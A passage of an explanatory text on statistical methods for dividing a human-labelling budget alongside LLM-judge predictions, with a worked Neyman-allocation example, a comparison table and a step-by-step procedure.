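People can also supply different kinds of judgments at different prices. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a case in which two models each predict a score for an item. A person can give the true score or, more cheaply, pick the closer prediction. That choice is also called a preference, though it concerns accuracy rather than taste.

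Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), works as follows:

1. Collect true scores for a pilot set.
2. Use the pilot to estimate how much each kind of judgment would reduce the variance of the final estimate.
3. Give each item a probability of receiving a true score, a comparison only, or no human judgment. Choose the probabilities that minimise the variance within the budget.
4. Collect the judgments and combine them with the models' predictions, allowing for each item's chance of selection.

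A simpler version uses the same probabilities for every item. For that version, Dong and colleagues prove that the best plan includes comparisons whenever

price of a true score / price of a comparison > information from a true score / information from a comparison

If a true score adds five times as much information as a comparison, beyond what the models' predictions already provide, comparisons are worth buying when a true score costs more than five times as much. Comparisons can't replace true scores entirely, because they don't show how far off the closer prediction is, and the variance grows without limit as the share of true scores approaches zero.

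The researchers tested PCAL in simulations and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They used the requests to estimate how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think", with predictions from GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model. PCAL gave narrower margins of error than spending the whole budget on true scores, and choosing items individually narrowed them further.

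But the comparisons in the politeness test came from the human scores, so they were always correct. Real people would sometimes pick the wrong prediction, which would make each comparison less informative. The price ratios, from 20 to 200, were also assumptions. PCAL leaves its pilot out of the final estimate too, and a developer with a small budget could hardly afford to set aside 1,000 true scores.

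### A worked budget

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 human votes to estimate a win rate. The items fall into two groups that the developer can tell apart in advance. On 80% of items, the model judge disagrees with people 5% of the time, and on the other 20% it disagrees 40% of the time. In each group its errors favour both assistants equally, so they average to zero.

Each error is +1 or −1, so the variance of the errors is 0.05 in the easier group and 0.40 in the harder one. The *spread*, or standard deviation, is 0.224 and 0.632. Neyman's rule divides the votes in proportion to group size times spread:

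- easier group: 0.8 × 0.224 = 0.179
- harder group: 0.2 × 0.632 = 0.126

The harder fifth of the items therefore gets 0.126 / (0.179 + 0.126), or about 41% of the votes. The variance of the estimate is (0.179 + 0.126)² / 1,000, about 22% lower than the 0.12 / 1,000 from allocating votes in proportion to group size. Achieving the same reduction with proportional allocation would require buying 287 more votes.

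Weighting the judge's labels separately in each group helps even more. If the win rate is near one half in both groups, the best weight is 0.9 for the easier group and 0.2 for the harder one, where the judge is barely better than chance. The table applies when there are enough judge labels for the error in their average to be negligible.

| Plan | Votes on easier items | Votes on harder items | Variance, compared with the second row | Margin of error |
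|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes only | 800 | 200 | 208% | 3.1 points |
| Votes by group size | 800 | 200 | 100% | 2.1 points |
| Votes by size times spread | 586 | 414 | 78% | 1.9 points |
| Votes by group size, judge weighted by group | 800 | 200 | 72% | 1.8 points |
| Both changes | 640 | 360 | 62% | 1.7 points |

Suppose the developer already knows that people split evenly on every item in the harder group. The judge would disagree with half the votes there, whichever response it chose, so Neyman's rule would assign 44% of the votes to that group. Those votes would be wasted, because the developer can enter 50% for the group without them. Collecting all 1,000 votes on the easier items instead cuts the variance by another 69% and the margin of error to 1.1 points.

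Neyman's rule doesn't separate the judge's mistakes from disagreement among people, even when the judge's label is given as a share. A correct prediction of 50% still differs from every vote by half a point on the 0-to-1 scale, so 36% of the votes would go to items on which people split evenly.

Skipping the group is safe only if the developer knows its average. If people actually prefer the new assistant 60% of the time on those items, the estimated overall win rate will be 2 points too low, which is more than the stated margin of error. A hundred votes on randomly chosen items from the group would be enough to catch a large mistake, because they would measure the group's average with a standard error of 5 points, or 1 point in the overall win rate.

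### A procedure for dividing the budget

1. **Choose the target.** Decide whose votes should count and which items the result should describe. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* points out that the best allocation depends on the objective. The methods above estimate an average, such as a win rate. Predicting the vote share on each item requires more votes per item, and choosing training data requires a different selection rule.

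2. **Run a random pilot with repeated votes.** Collect votes from two different people on each of about 200 random items. The cost-optimal evaluation study also used 200 items to set its rules when it had no related data, though with one label each. Random selection matters for the same reason as in the audits described earlier.

3. **Measure the judge's error by group.** Define a few groups before looking at the votes, for instance by topic, difference in length or the judge's confidence. In each group, compare the judge with people and people with one another. To separate the model's mistakes from human disagreement, score each vote as 1 or 0, subtract the model's predicted share, and multiply the two people's results. Averaged over many items, this product equals the average squared error in the predicted shares. It is about zero for correctly predicted even splits and 0.81 if the model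 predicts 5% where the true share is 95%.

4. **Allocate the remaining votes.** Divide them by group size times error spread. If votes in one group cost more, divide that group's share by the square root of the price before scaling the shares to fit the budget. Small mistakes in the allocation do little harm. Sending 50% of the votes to the harder group in the worked example, instead of 41%, would raise the variance by only 3%. Use the pilot to set the judge's weight, and fresh votes to calculate the margin of error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the same small sample does both jobs, the usual formula always makes the estimate look more precise than human labels alone, even if the judge has added nothing.

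5. **Keep a random sample.** Leave every item some chance of getting a human vote, including those on which the judge is confident and those that the developer believes to be even splits. *Who Drifted* builds in a minimum of this kind when a strong LLM judge checks a cheap one, and raises the rate as evidence of a problem accumulates. It doesn't rely on the cheap judge to say when to check, because that judge can't see the errors the checks are meant to find.
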